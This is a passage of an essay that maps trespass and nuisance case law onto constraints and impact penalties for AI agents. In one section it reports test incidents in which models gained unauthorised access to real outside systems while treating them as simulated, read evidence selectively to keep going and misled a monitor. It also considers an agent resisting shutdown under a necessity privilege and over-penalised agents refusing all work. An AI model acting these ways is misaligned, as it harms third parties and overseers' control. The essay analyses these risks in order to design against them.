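Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, property scholars who are both drafting the new Restatement, explain the difference between trespass and nuisance by the effort of acquiring information. As Schremmer summarises their work, a standard right to exclude everyone from a thing reduces what people must know to respect that right. A driver outside the Jacques' field needs to know only where the boundary is and whether the owner has given permission, not who the owner is, what the field is for or what happened in an old lawsuit. The owner can protect every present and future use of the field without listing any of them.

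A boundary rule saves courts from weighing each crossing, but it also excludes crossings that would do more good than harm. This is tolerable when the people concerned can find each other and bargain, as Steenberg and the Jacques could. In nuisance disputes, however, the noise and smells come from activities that people have every right to carry on, and a rule against any noise crossing a boundary would stop most of them. Courts therefore examine how loud the noise is, how often it occurs and how badly it affects the neighbors. Merrill and Smith add that most people already find "keep out" intuitive, and that it gives contracts and legislation a simple rule to which they can add exceptions.

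Their argument applies quite directly to agents. Most of Qu and colleagues' coding agents deleted a backup file that looked stale. To learn that the file mattered, an agent would have had to find out what else depended on it, but it needed only a statement of its permissions to learn that the file was outside its task.

Software can read thousands of pages in minutes, so it can quickly gather information that somebody has written down. But much of what makes a file valuable, such as a plan to use it next month, is in people's heads, where software can't read it.

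### Entry deep underground

A dispute about oil and gas tests the theory's limits. The boundary rule works well near the surface, because a neighbour's foundations are either under one's garden or not. Deep underground, oil and gas sit in tiny pores in the rock and flow towards any well that lowers the pressure. Under the rule of capture, courts have long allowed landowners to drain fluids from beneath a neighbour's land through a well on their own side. But drilling at a slant, so that the well passes under the neighbour's land, may be a trespass.

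Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, falls awkwardly between these. A company pumps fluid into a well to crack the surrounding rock, and the cracks may cross a property boundary. In *Briggs v. Southwestern Energy Production*, landowners alleged that fracking on the neighbouring tract was a trespass. A divided Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2020 that they had to show a physical entry into their land. Merrill and Smith welcomed the decision because the court applied a simple rule, whose result an attentive reader of the law could have predicted, and left finer adjustments, such as the spacing of wells, to contracts and regulators. They acknowledged that it is hard to prove a fluid or fracture has crossed a boundary far underground.

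Schremmer argues that when a resource can flow, courts mostly require actual harm as well as an entry, because no owner can keep exclusive control of gas in a shared reservoir, or of the connected spaces into which companies inject waste water and carbon dioxide. Neighbours' rights in such a resource depend on one another. Schremmer thinks requiring harm would guide drillers at least as well as the draft's rule and leave more room for regulation, which strong exclusive rights have sometimes obstructed.

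Merrill and Smith's own theory seems to support Schremmer. A boundary reduces how much people need to know only if they can tell when they are about to cross it, and a driller sending fluid into cracked rock often cannot. The rule is easy to know at any depth, but it becomes harder to apply further down. Likewise, a hard constraint on an agent would require that the agent can detect a crossing before it acts and that somebody can control what is behind the boundary.

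Folders and accounts meet both conditions, but processor time on a busy server does not, because every job draws on the same supply and no single command marks the point where one team starts using another's share. An administrator can change this by giving each team a quota, which divides the supply into shares with clear boundaries. Without quotas, a constraint such as "never take another team's processor time" would run into the same problem as the fracking cases, and the agent's use would have to be judged by some measure of harm instead.

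### Movable property and harmless contact

For movable property, there is no liability at common law without harm, even where the boundary is obvious. Under the second Restatement of Torts, someone who meddles with another person's belongings is liable only if they take the belongings away, damage them, deprive the owner of their use for a substantial time or cause some related injury. An owner may use reasonable force to stop a stranger from leaning on their parked car, but cannot recover even nominal damages if the leaning does no harm.

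The California Supreme Court applied this rule to computers in *Intel v. Hamidi* in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former engineer at the chipmaker Intel, sent six emails criticising its employment practices over nearly two years, each to as many as 35,000 employees. He bypassed no security barrier and removed anyone who asked to leave his list. Intel tried to block the messages, failed and sued for trespass to its servers. It based its claim mainly on the time its staff had spent reading the emails and trying to stop them. The court held, by four votes to three, that a message does not amount to this tort unless it damages the computer system or impairs its working. The court declined to treat a server like land, where any unwanted entry would have been enough.

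The two torts offer designers different rules for an agent that touches something without changing it. If the rule for movable property governed the shared servers, an agent could look through another team's personnel files as long as it altered nothing, which few companies would accept. An agent would need consent to send an unexpected email or request a public web page if the rule for land governed every contact between computers.

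The better dividing line is probably whether the owner has closed off the property. Intel ran its mail system to receive messages from outside, and Hamidi used it the way everyone else did. A folder behind an access control is more like the Jacques' field, and an agent should stay out of it even if entering would do no damage. A test of harm fits better for systems that are open to the public, although it misses the large burden that thousands of agents can create when each adds a small one.

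The rule for movable property also rests on the assumption that owners can protect themselves. Intel knew whose messages it was trying to block, but site owners cannot protect themselves this way if they cannot tell an agent from a customer.

### The user's permission and the site's

That is part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. When a user asks, the assistant enters the user's password-protected Amazon account, looks for products and buys them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string (a line of text that identifies software to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

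Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Its claims, however, rested on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian statute, both of which forbid unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had agreed to, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

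On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, set the injunction aside. The statute applies to a person who accesses a computer. The judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the customers were accessing Amazon through their own machines. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes the court's concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. McCarthy also stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service.

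Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners should be able to set the terms on which potentially destructive agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and at about the same time blocked another shopping agent, Meta's Muse. The injunction is no longer in force, but the case continues. In May, before the appeal ruling, Judge Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

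The August ruling decides who accessed Amazon's computers only for the purposes of one statute, so a designer still has to decide whose permission an agent needs. In property law, a tenant can generally invite guests up the shared stairs without asking the landlord. On that model, a customer's permission covers anything the customer could have done in the account. But a shop can usually turn away a personal shopper, even one carrying the customer's money, and on that model Amazon could refuse the agent. Possession does not settle the question, because Amazon controls the servers and the customer controls the account.

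Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's account, worries that if a website's terms could turn any visit into a trespass, people would have to check whether they had permission before ordinary daily activities. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes clear to Perplexity, and that server operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors, even though they will claim more control than they should have.

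The first worry, about the effort of learning a site's conditions, is weaker for an agent than for a person. An agent can read in seconds the forty pages of conditions that someone buying a kettle would skip. The second worry remains, because an agent that obeyed every restriction it read would let each site decide which competitors its customers may use. Constantin reports that Amazon, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, complained that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages.

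A narrower rule would require an agent to identify itself and respect a refusal addressed to it or to agents of its kind. Such a refusal is as clear as the Jacques', and identification lets the site enforce it without going to court. Amazon asked for roughly this when it blocked Muse. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that applications that buy for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Under this rule, site owners could still refuse for a bad reason, as the Jacques could, and users would lose some useful services. If a site has not refused, the customer's permission seems enough for ordinary shopping.

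### When the agent is mistaken about where it is

Perplexity knew that the store was real, but in the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, several Claude models had instructions that described their surroundings wrongly. To test their cybersecurity ability, Anthropic gave each model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. In four incidents, involving seven test runs, models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. None of the prompts listed the systems that were part of the exercise.

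Claude Opus 4.7 is the easier case under the intent rule. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's. In trespass law, a sincere but mistaken belief that one has permission is no defence, with a traditional exception where the possessor caused the mistake. Anthropic's instructions helped cause this mistake, but the exception does not apply because the company whose systems the model entered did nothing to cause it.

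Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, but it probably still had the minimal intent that trespass requires. It meant to enter the particular systems it had found, and even a simulated computer is a program running on somebody's machine. Its mistake was about what those systems were and whose they were, which a trespasser need not know. The model was somewhat like someone who sits down at what they take to be a flight simulator and unknowingly steers a real drone onto a farm, but that person does not intend contact with anybody's land.

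The model's stated belief also may not fully explain its conduct. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw individual results without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. In July, the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said.

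These findings are a good reason not to accept mistake as an excuse for an agent. If believing that its surroundings are simulated lifts the constraint, a model pursuing a goal has an incentive to reach that belief. The belief can also mislead automated monitors. One of those Anthropic tested afterwards read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted that the surroundings were simulated, and missed the incident. Checking the target against a list of permitted systems would not have depended on the model's own account.

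In trespass law, a mistake still matters later, when a court chooses the remedy. Under the American Law Institute's draft, a person who reasonably mistakes a boundary must pay for actual damage, but has not shown the wilfulness that can justify punitive damages. If someone builds over a boundary by mistake, courts usually treat the mistake as a reason not to order the structure removed. Developers can likewise separate whether an agent crossed a boundary from how to correct it, and the incidents suggest that they should. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, although it continued in most of the reruns. Both models crossed the boundary, but they need different retraining.

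The people who set up the test also bear responsibility. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the evaluations, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. In law, their fault would not excuse whoever carried out the intrusion. If a contractor sends workers to clear the wrong field, the workers are trespassing and the contractor is liable as well. Anthropic's engineers did not intend any entry into outside systems, so a claim against the company for its part in the set-up would more naturally be for negligence than trespass.

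An AI model cannot pay damages, so the practical question for it is what rule it should have followed. Anthropic says Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail. This would be unreasonable if it required a model to treat every simulated machine as real, because nobody could then test the model's skills. Listing the permitted targets in the prompt avoids this problem, because the model may attack anything on the list and stays out of everything else, without having to decide whether any of it is real.

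Newer models still need such a rule. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that the older model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, which makes the 30% figure hard to interpret, but they could also mistake a real system with a few artificial features for a simulation.

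### Necessity

Trespass law does allow some deliberate entries onto other people's property. In November 1904, a man named Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm came up. He tied his boat to a dock on Putnam's island. Putnam's employee untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking the boat and injuring the family. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court held that these facts, if proved, entitled Ploof to damages. The danger had given him a right to use the dock, so Putnam had no right to cast him off.

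*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a 1910 Minnesota case, settled who bears the cost. The steamship Reynolds had finished unloading at Vincent's dock when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the wind damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the storm had driven a drifting ship into the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. A dissenting judge argued that anyone who builds a dock and does business there accepts the risk of storms.

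The two cases make up the doctrine of private necessity. A person may enter or use another's property when the danger reasonably appears greater than the harm the entry will do, but must pay for the damage. This duty to pay gives a captain a reason to weigh damage to the dock against damage to the ship, since the shipowner bears the loss either way. Courts have been more lenient toward officials who act for the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to a man whose house the authorities had blown up to stop a fire from spreading through San Francisco.

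An absolute constraint has no such exception. Suppose an agent looking after shared servers notices at three in the morning that another team's faulty program is filling the disk. In ten minutes everyone's records will start to become corrupted, and nobody is answering the emergency number. The agent could stop the program, but only by entering an account that is closed to it. A human engineer with the password would probably log in and apologise later, whereas an agent under an absolute constraint would stay out of the account and keep ringing the emergency number.

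There are good reasons to limit the agent to ringing. One is that unjustified entries could outnumber justified ones. Suppose that one task in 10,000 involves a real emergency of this kind, and that the agent always recognises it. Suppose also that the agent mistakenly sees an emergency in one in every 1,000 ordinary tasks. Over 10,000 tasks it will make one justified entry and about ten unjustified ones. A sailor caught in a storm is much less likely to be wrong about the emergency. An agent's error rate might also be higher than this, because the biased reasoning in Anthropic's incidents led models towards whatever conclusion let the task continue, and "this is an emergency" is another such conclusion. Someone who wanted the agent to break in could also send it a message describing an invented emergency.

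The requirement to pay does not transfer well to AI agents. An agent has no money, and subtracting points from its reward gives nothing to the team whose system it entered. The company that runs the agent could compensate that team, but this would affect the agent's choice only if the payment also lowered its reward, which would turn the constraint back into a penalty.

In *Ploof*, necessity gave the sailor permission to tie up and also took away the dock owner's right to untie him. An agent with the same privilege would be justified in resisting people trying to remove it. A rule that sometimes justified an agent in keeping people away from its off switch would defeat the purpose of AUP's penalty on gains. At a minimum, any privilege for agents should preserve the owner's right to expel the agent, even when the owner is wrong to do so.

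Advance consent can do for agents much of what necessity does for sailors. The teams could agree that an agent may pause any program that threatens the whole disk, if it deletes nothing and reports at once. The agent at three in the morning would then have permission, and the constraint would stay intact. Such an agreement covers only emergencies that somebody foresaw, and nobody can list every side effect. But this list can be much shorter because it contains only the few exceptions, and in an unforeseen case the agent waits for a person rather than acting on its own judgment.

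Waiting for permission is harder to defend when a life is at stake. If a delivery robot hears someone calling for help inside a burning house, few people would want it to stay outside because it lacks the owner's permission. Breaking ten doors by mistake would be acceptable for each person rescued, but deleting ten databases by mistake to prevent one late report would do far more harm than good. The Vermont court gave special weight to preserving human life, and a designer who grants agents any privilege of necessity could reasonably limit it to saving lives.

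## How much interference is too much?

Stepping over a boundary once is trespass even if it does no harm, but a neighbour's noise or smoke is a nuisance only above a certain level. Judges have argued since at least the nineteenth century about where that level lies and whether a useful activity may exceed it. An agent on shared servers raises the same questions whenever its job slows other jobs.

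### Substantial interference

In 2007 a pipeline company started a gas compressor station across the road from Andrew and Shannon Gardiner's ranch in Texas. The station had four diesel engines, each bigger than a mobile home, and at least one usually ran day and night. The company spent four years adding insulation and sound walls, and its expert concluded that the noise on the ranch was acceptable for farmland. Neighbours testified that the station still sounded like a locomotive. A jury found that the noise had cut the ranch's value by more than $2 million, but an appeal court ordered a new trial.

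In 2016, the Supreme Court of Texas upheld the order for a new trial in *Crosstex North Texas Pipeline, L.P. v. Andrew Gardiner and Shannon Gardiner*, and Justice Boyd's opinion set out what counts as a nuisance. The interference with a neighbour's use of their land must be substantial, and the discomfort or annoyance must be unreasonable for a person of ordinary sensibilities. The word "substantial" excludes trifles, such as the smell of a stable drifting over a fence now and then. By contrast, an early Texas court allowed a claim where stored gunpowder kept the neighbours in constant alarm and stopped them renting out their land at any price. Courts also consider how long an interference lasts and how often it recurs.

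"Unreasonable" describes the effect on the neighbour, not the defendant's conduct. Boyd stressed this because lawyers often confuse the two. A company can run a lawful plant with great care and still cause a nuisance. In *Padilla v. Lawrence*, Judge Minzner (1984) upheld an award of $22,000 to a New Mexico family living about 600 feet from a plant that processed bark and manure. The smell, dust and flies had driven a couple out of their home of 25 years. It was no defence that the company had tried to reduce the problem and had complied with the city's requirements. By the same reasoning, an agent's side effects are not acceptable just because it stayed within its permissions.

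A nuisance is intentional if the actor knows that the interference is happening or is substantially certain to happen, even if the actor does not wish to disturb the neighbour. An agent that predicts its job will make other teams' reports late, and runs it anyway, causes the delay intentionally in this sense.

Most impact penalties have no equivalent of the threshold. They charge the agent for the first second of delay, which is one reason why a heavily penalised agent may refuse to do anything. A designer could subtract a tolerated amount θ before applying the penalty weight λ:

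$$\lambda \max(D - \theta,\; 0)$$

$D$ is the total interference the agent causes over some period, and the choice of period matters. Suppose θ is five minutes and the agent splits its work into twelve jobs, each of which delays the same report by four minutes. If the designer measures each job separately, the agent incurs no penalty for making the report 48 minutes late. Measuring $D$ over the whole night counts all 48 minutes. Courts similarly consider how often an interference recurs.

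### Sensitive neighbours and spiteful ones

In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), a landlord let one floor of a building to a paper merchant and kept the cellar for making paper boxes, which needed hot, dry air. The heat rose through the floor and dried out the merchant's brown paper, which lost weight and therefore value. The English Court of Appeal rejected the merchant's claim because the heat would not have harmed ordinary paper or bothered the people working there. A person with an exceptionally delicate trade could not restrict a neighbour's lawful activities just because they harmed that trade.

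Sensitive claimants can still usually recover their full loss when the interference would harm ordinary users too. A Canadian florist did so in 1951 for orchids damaged by factory fumes that would also have harmed hardier plants.

Courts ask how the interference would affect an ordinary person, so the standard does not depend on how upset a particular claimant is or claims to be. Boyd cited a treatise that recommends looking at market value for the same reason. If a house has become harder to sell, other people must dislike the noise too. On the shared servers, a team whose report fails whenever it starts a minute late is like the paper merchant, and an agent should not have to assume that every job is so fragile. But the team could mark its job as sensitive to delay, and an agent could read that mark with almost no effort. It is then harder to justify the agent ignoring a need it could easily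 meet.

Malice can make an otherwise tolerable interference unlawful. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner asked a fox breeder to remove a sign that he thought would put off buyers of his building plots. When the breeder refused, the landowner had his son fire a gun near the boundary during the breeding season, when a disturbed vixen may refuse to mate or may kill her young. The landowner lost, even though fox breeding is unusually sensitive to disturbance and people may normally shoot on their own land. Section 829 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts similarly treats significant harm as unreasonable when causing it is the actor's sole purpose.

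The landowner harmed the foxes as a means of making money. An agent could also harm others as a means to its goal, without anything like spite. If designers reward it for finishing ahead of other teams' agents, it can gain as much by slowing those agents down as by speeding itself up. A designer who follows the fox case would not reward the agent for an advantage it gains by harming someone else, even if the harm is small enough to be tolerable as a side effect.

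### Give and take

Most interference is neither spiteful nor trivial, and in these cases the tests conflict. The arguments on both sides draw heavily on *Bamford v Turnley*, an English case decided on appeal in 1862. The defendant burned bricks in a kiln on his own land, and the fumes made a neighbouring household ill. The trial court excused him because he was making the bricks to build a house there. The appeal court disagreed, and one of its judges, George Bramwell, wrote an opinion that courts still quote.

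Bramwell first addressed the argument that a neighbour must put up with an activity because it benefits the public. He reasoned that the public is only the individuals in it, so an activity benefits the public only if some people's gains exceed other people's losses. The people who gain could then compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. His example was a railway whose trains burn down a wood beside the line. Suppose the railway company owned the wood. If it would not run the trains at the cost of losing the wood, the trains are not worth running. If it would still run them, it can afford to pay the wood's actual owner, and it ought to do so.

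Bramwell's argument shows that payment is possible whenever an activity is worthwhile overall, but not that the defendant can always pay, because some of the railway's benefits go to people who never buy a ticket, such as a shopkeeper near the station. The arithmetic alone also doesn't show that the losers should be paid. Bramwell based that step on a sense of fairness that most people share.

Bramwell then made an exception for acts necessary for the common and ordinary use of land and houses, provided people do them "conveniently", which later judges have taken to mean with proper consideration for the neighbours. His examples included burning weeds and making a noise during repairs. He called the exception a rule of "give and take, live and let live". Everyone both causes and suffers small nuisances of this kind, so each owner gains about as much from the exception as they lose.

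### The viewing platform

The UK Supreme Court based its 2023 decision in *Fearn v Tate Gallery* on that exception. In 2016 the Tate Modern art gallery opened a viewing platform on the top floor of a new ten-storey building in London. Between 500,000 and 600,000 people visited it each year. From its south side they could see straight into nearby flats with mainly glass walls. Many looked in, waved, took photographs and posted them online, and a few brought binoculars. Lord Leggatt compared living in the flats to "being on display in a zoo", as quoted in 5RB's *Supreme Court win for flat owners in Fearn v Tate* (2023).

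Leggatt and two other judges found the Tate liable. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, an ordinary person would have considered the intrusion substantial. The Tate would not have been liable if its use of the land had been common and ordinary. But the majority held that inviting the public to admire a view was not an ordinary use, even for a museum in a built-up part of London. They also held that the platform's value to the public could affect the choice of remedy but not whether there was a nuisance.

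The trial judge had instead asked whether the Tate's use was reasonable, and thought the owners could put up blinds or net curtains. The majority thought this wrongly made the victims responsible for dealing with someone else's abnormal use of land. The glass walls would have mattered only if the Tate's use had been ordinary, because the owners could not then have complained of an intrusion caused by the design of their flats.

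Lord Sales and Lord Kitchin dissented. They agreed that being watched at home could be a nuisance, but they wanted to judge both sides by an objective standard of reasonableness that took account of the area. They thought reciprocity requires compromise from everyone, and that the trial judge had been entitled to find that the flats were unusual for the area and that their owners could take normal steps to screen themselves.

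Both sides therefore relied on reciprocity. The majority meant a rough balance between neighbours who impose similar burdens on each other, which the Tate had upset because the flats did not expose it to crowds of onlookers in return. The dissenters meant the adjustments each side could make, such as putting up a cheap blind. The dissent's approach is more likely to lead to the least burdensome solution, but the majority's rule is easier to follow in advance because the Tate could apply it without knowing what curtains would cost the residents opposite or how much those residents disliked them.

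The rule has drawbacks. A writer for Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found it surprising that an ordinary use of land should escape liability even when it interferes substantially with a neighbour's ordinary use. In a 1999 case, council tenants in London complained that they could hear almost everything their neighbours did through badly insulated walls. The court found no nuisance because the neighbours were only living in their homes. The verdict can also depend on how a court describes the activity, since running an art museum is ordinary in that part of London but letting half a million people a year look out from its top floor is not.

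### Weighing harm against usefulness

American courts have been more willing to consider the value of the defendant's activity. Under the first Restatement of Torts, an intentional interference was unreasonable unless the usefulness of the defendant's conduct outweighed the gravity of the harm. A factory that was useful enough could therefore harm its neighbours without owing them damages.

Members of the American Law Institute challenged this in 1970, while they were revising the Restatement. Robert Keeton, a law professor, proposed that a defendant should be liable when the harm was more than a neighbour could reasonably be asked to bear without compensation, however useful the activity. William Prosser, who was in charge of the draft, accepted that many courts already awarded damages in such cases but opposed changing the main rule. Keeton won the vote, and § 826 of the second Restatement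 now contains two alternative tests. An intentional interference is unreasonable if either

- (a) the harm is grave enough to outweigh the utility of what the actor is doing, or
- (b) the harm is serious, and paying for it and for similar harm to others would not make it infeasible to continue the activity.

Neighbouring sections list the factors that determine gravity and utility. Gravity includes the extent and character of the harm, the social value of the disrupted use and how burdensome it would be for the victim to avoid the harm. Utility includes the social value of the activity's main purpose and how impractical it would be to prevent the interference. Other sections cover particular situations. Under § 829A, severe harm is unreasonable if it is more than the victim should have to bear without compensation. Under § 830, significant harm is unreasonable if the actor could practicably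 avoid all or part of it without undue hardship. Section 831 covers activities that do not suit the area but disrupt others that do.

Two Idaho courts disagreed over the two halves of § 826 in a case about a cattle feedlot, a yard where farmers fatten cattle before slaughter. The feedlot had expanded in 1977 to hold about 9,000 animals, and nearby homeowners complained of the smell, the flies, and air and water pollution. The trial judge told the jury to weigh the harm against the feedlot's social value and the interests of the whole community. The jury found no nuisance, so the homeowners received nothing.

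Writing for the Idaho Court of Appeals in *Carpenter v. Double R Cattle Co., Inc.* (1983), Judge Burnett ordered a new trial and adopted § 826(b). Without it, he argued, a large business that was important to the local economy would owe its neighbours less than a small one that did the same damage. He also argued that if a feedlot does not pay for the harm it causes, beef sells for less than its true cost and the neighbours in effect subsidise everyone who eats it.

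The feedlot's owners objected that (b) would make them liable to anyone they annoyed. Burnett replied that harm is "serious" only if it is substantial and worse than the harm from other activities customary in the area. The owners also objected that a profitable company would have to pay where a struggling one would not. He answered that "feasible" refers to the kind of activity, not to the company's finances. If paying everyone affected would end feedlots, an order to pay would amount to an order to close, and the homeowners would have to satisfy (a) instead.

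The homeowners, for their part, worried that under (b) a rich company could ruin its neighbours' lives as long as it kept paying. Because of this concern, Burnett left open the possibility of a court order to protect health, safety or fundamental freedoms.

The Idaho Supreme Court rejected § 826(b) in 1985. It held that even in a claim for damages, a court must weigh the harm against the activity's utility and its value to the community, according to LexPlug's summary, *Carpenter v. The Double R Cattle Company, Inc*. The majority pointed out that Idaho was thinly populated and depended on farming, timber, mining and industry. Justice Bistline, dissenting in *Carpenter v. Double R Cattle Co., Inc*, replied that if people were so rare in Idaho, "maybe there is all the more reason to protect them". He argued that the feedlot would not close if it had to pay, because it could charge more for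 its beef, and the people who ate it would then bear a cost that was falling on a few households. By then Minzner, in New Mexico, had relied on the 1983 ruling.

Bistline's argument is stronger, at least where paying compensation would not end the activity. The community's interest in beef justifies keeping the feedlot open, but not leaving the neighbors uncompensated. However, the majority's test is simpler to apply, which matters to a designer, because an agent applying (b) needs some way to pay compensation.

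### One night on the shared servers

The tests are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose the nightly data job is worth 100 to the team that wants it, and running it at full speed causes the other teams 60 in harm by delaying their reports. The agent could throttle the job, limiting its processor use. The job would then finish later and be worth 20 less, but the harm would fall to 10.

| Test | Full speed (worth 100, harm 60) | Throttled (worth 80, harm 10) |
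|---|---|---|
| § 826(a): gravity against utility | Allowed, since 60 is less than 100 | Allowed |
| § 826(b): serious harm, feasible to compensate | Unreasonable without payment | Allowed if a harm of 10 is not serious |
| § 830: avoidable harm | Unreasonable, since 20 would prevent 50 | Allowed unless another cheap precaution exists |
| Common and ordinary use | Depends on what jobs are usual on these machines | Probably allowed |

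The first verdict depends on comparing the whole job with the whole harm, but the agent's real choice is between running at full speed and running throttled. Full speed adds 20 in benefit and 50 in harm to the others, and on that comparison § 826(a) gives the opposite answer. A court might reach that answer because the factors for utility include how hard the harm is to prevent. A designer who writes "the benefits must outweigh the harms" into an agent's instructions should therefore say which alternatives the agent must compare. Otherwise, a job with a large enough benefit will pass the test however carelessly the agent does it.

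Section 830 makes that comparison directly. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* finds a similar idea in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, a 1970 New York case about dust from a cement works. On this reading, harm is unreasonable if the people responsible could eliminate it without ending or crippling the activity. The harm that remains is an acceptable part of a productive activity, but fairness requires those who profit from it to pay for the harm. The throttled job would go ahead, and its team would owe the others 10.

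Under § 826(b), the agent may run at full speed if its team pays the others 60, which leaves 40. Throttling and paying 10 leaves 70, so a team that had to pay would want the agent to throttle, though the rule does not require it. But the payment might not be feasible. If only 40 of the job's value went to the team and the other 60 to customers who paid nothing extra, the team could not cover a harm of 60 out of its own gain. The job would not be unreasonable under § 826(a) either, because the harm would still be less than the total value, so the other teams would bear the loss.

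Under the test in *Fearn*, the answer depends on what the other teams normally do, not on the figure of 100. If every team runs heavy jobs overnight and each delays the others about equally, the job is part of the give and take, even though it costs the others 60 that night. If no other team takes most of the processors for four hours, the job is like the viewing platform. An agent could check the server's logs to find out which is true, without estimating what anyone's report is worth.

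Suppose the other teams could avoid the whole delay by starting their reports earlier, at a cost to them of 5. Throttling would cost more, at 20, and still leave a harm of 10. The dissenters in *Fearn* would probably expect the teams to start earlier, but the majority would not if the agent's use was abnormal. An agent has no authority to reschedule other people's work, but it could ask the teams to start earlier and throttle itself if they refused.

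An impact penalty turns all this into a price. If it measures the other teams' losses, the agent scores 100 − 60λ at full speed and 80 − 10λ when throttled. It throttles if

$$80 - 10\lambda > 100 - 60\lambda$$

which is true when λ exceeds 0.4. That figure is the cost of the precaution, 20, divided by the harm it prevents, 50. If λ rises above 8, the score for the throttled job also becomes negative, and the agent does nothing.

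Bramwell's railway example suggests where in that range to set λ. He imagined one owner who received the gain from the trains and bore the loss of the wood. The company that owns the servers is in the same position, because it employs all the teams. It would want λ to be 1, so that a loss to one team counts as much as a gain to another. The throttled job then scores 70 and the full-speed job 40. A higher λ would make sense if the agent tended to underestimate the harm it caused.

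### Whose loss counts?

The calculation assumes that the penalty measures what the other teams lose, but attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent itself could achieve. The late reports hardly affect that, so the penalty is close to zero at either speed. The agent scores about 100 at full speed and 80 when throttled, and raising λ barely changes either score. In nuisance law, the relevant harm is the neighbour's loss of use and enjoyment, and the defendant's own future options are irrelevant.

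Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a closer match. Their agent finishes its task and leaves the world in a state $s'$, in which others then have to act. For its last step it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its own task reward and γ is the discount on the future. Each $V$ is a value function, a rule that gives the total reward somebody could expect from a given state onwards. The agent may not know who will come after it or what they will want, so it averages over the possibilities, and $P(V)$ is the probability of each. The two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count. With $\alpha_2$ at zero the agent is indifferent to everyone else.

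This formula also rewards the agent for making others better off, which nuisance law does not require of a neighbour. A second version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started. The agent then gets no credit for improvements. The connection with impact penalties becomes clear if one rewrites the new term:

$$\min(V(s'), V(s_0)) = V(s_0) - \max(V(s_0) - V(s'),\; 0)$$

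The agent cannot change $V(s_0)$, so its choice of final state affects only the second part, the loss it causes to others. The result is an impact penalty on other people's losses, with $\alpha_2$ in place of λ. A third version considers only the value function that gives the worst result, to guard against rare disasters.

In one of the paper's illustrations, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. With the basic formula, it leaves the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for whichever agent is furthest away. When it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off. The basic formula resembles § 826(a), in that a gain to several neighbours can outweigh a loss to one. The version that ignores improvements is closer to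 the idea behind § 826(b), that whoever loses has a complaint of their own.

In another example, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent loses 1 for each step it takes, and the gardener loses 20 whenever somebody walks through. An agent that gives the gardener no weight crosses the garden, and one that gives the gardener the same weight as itself walks around it. At a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer way. Nuisance law would not require a passer-by to build a fence. Giving one person's welfare a high weight can make an agent leave other people worse off, as well as itself.

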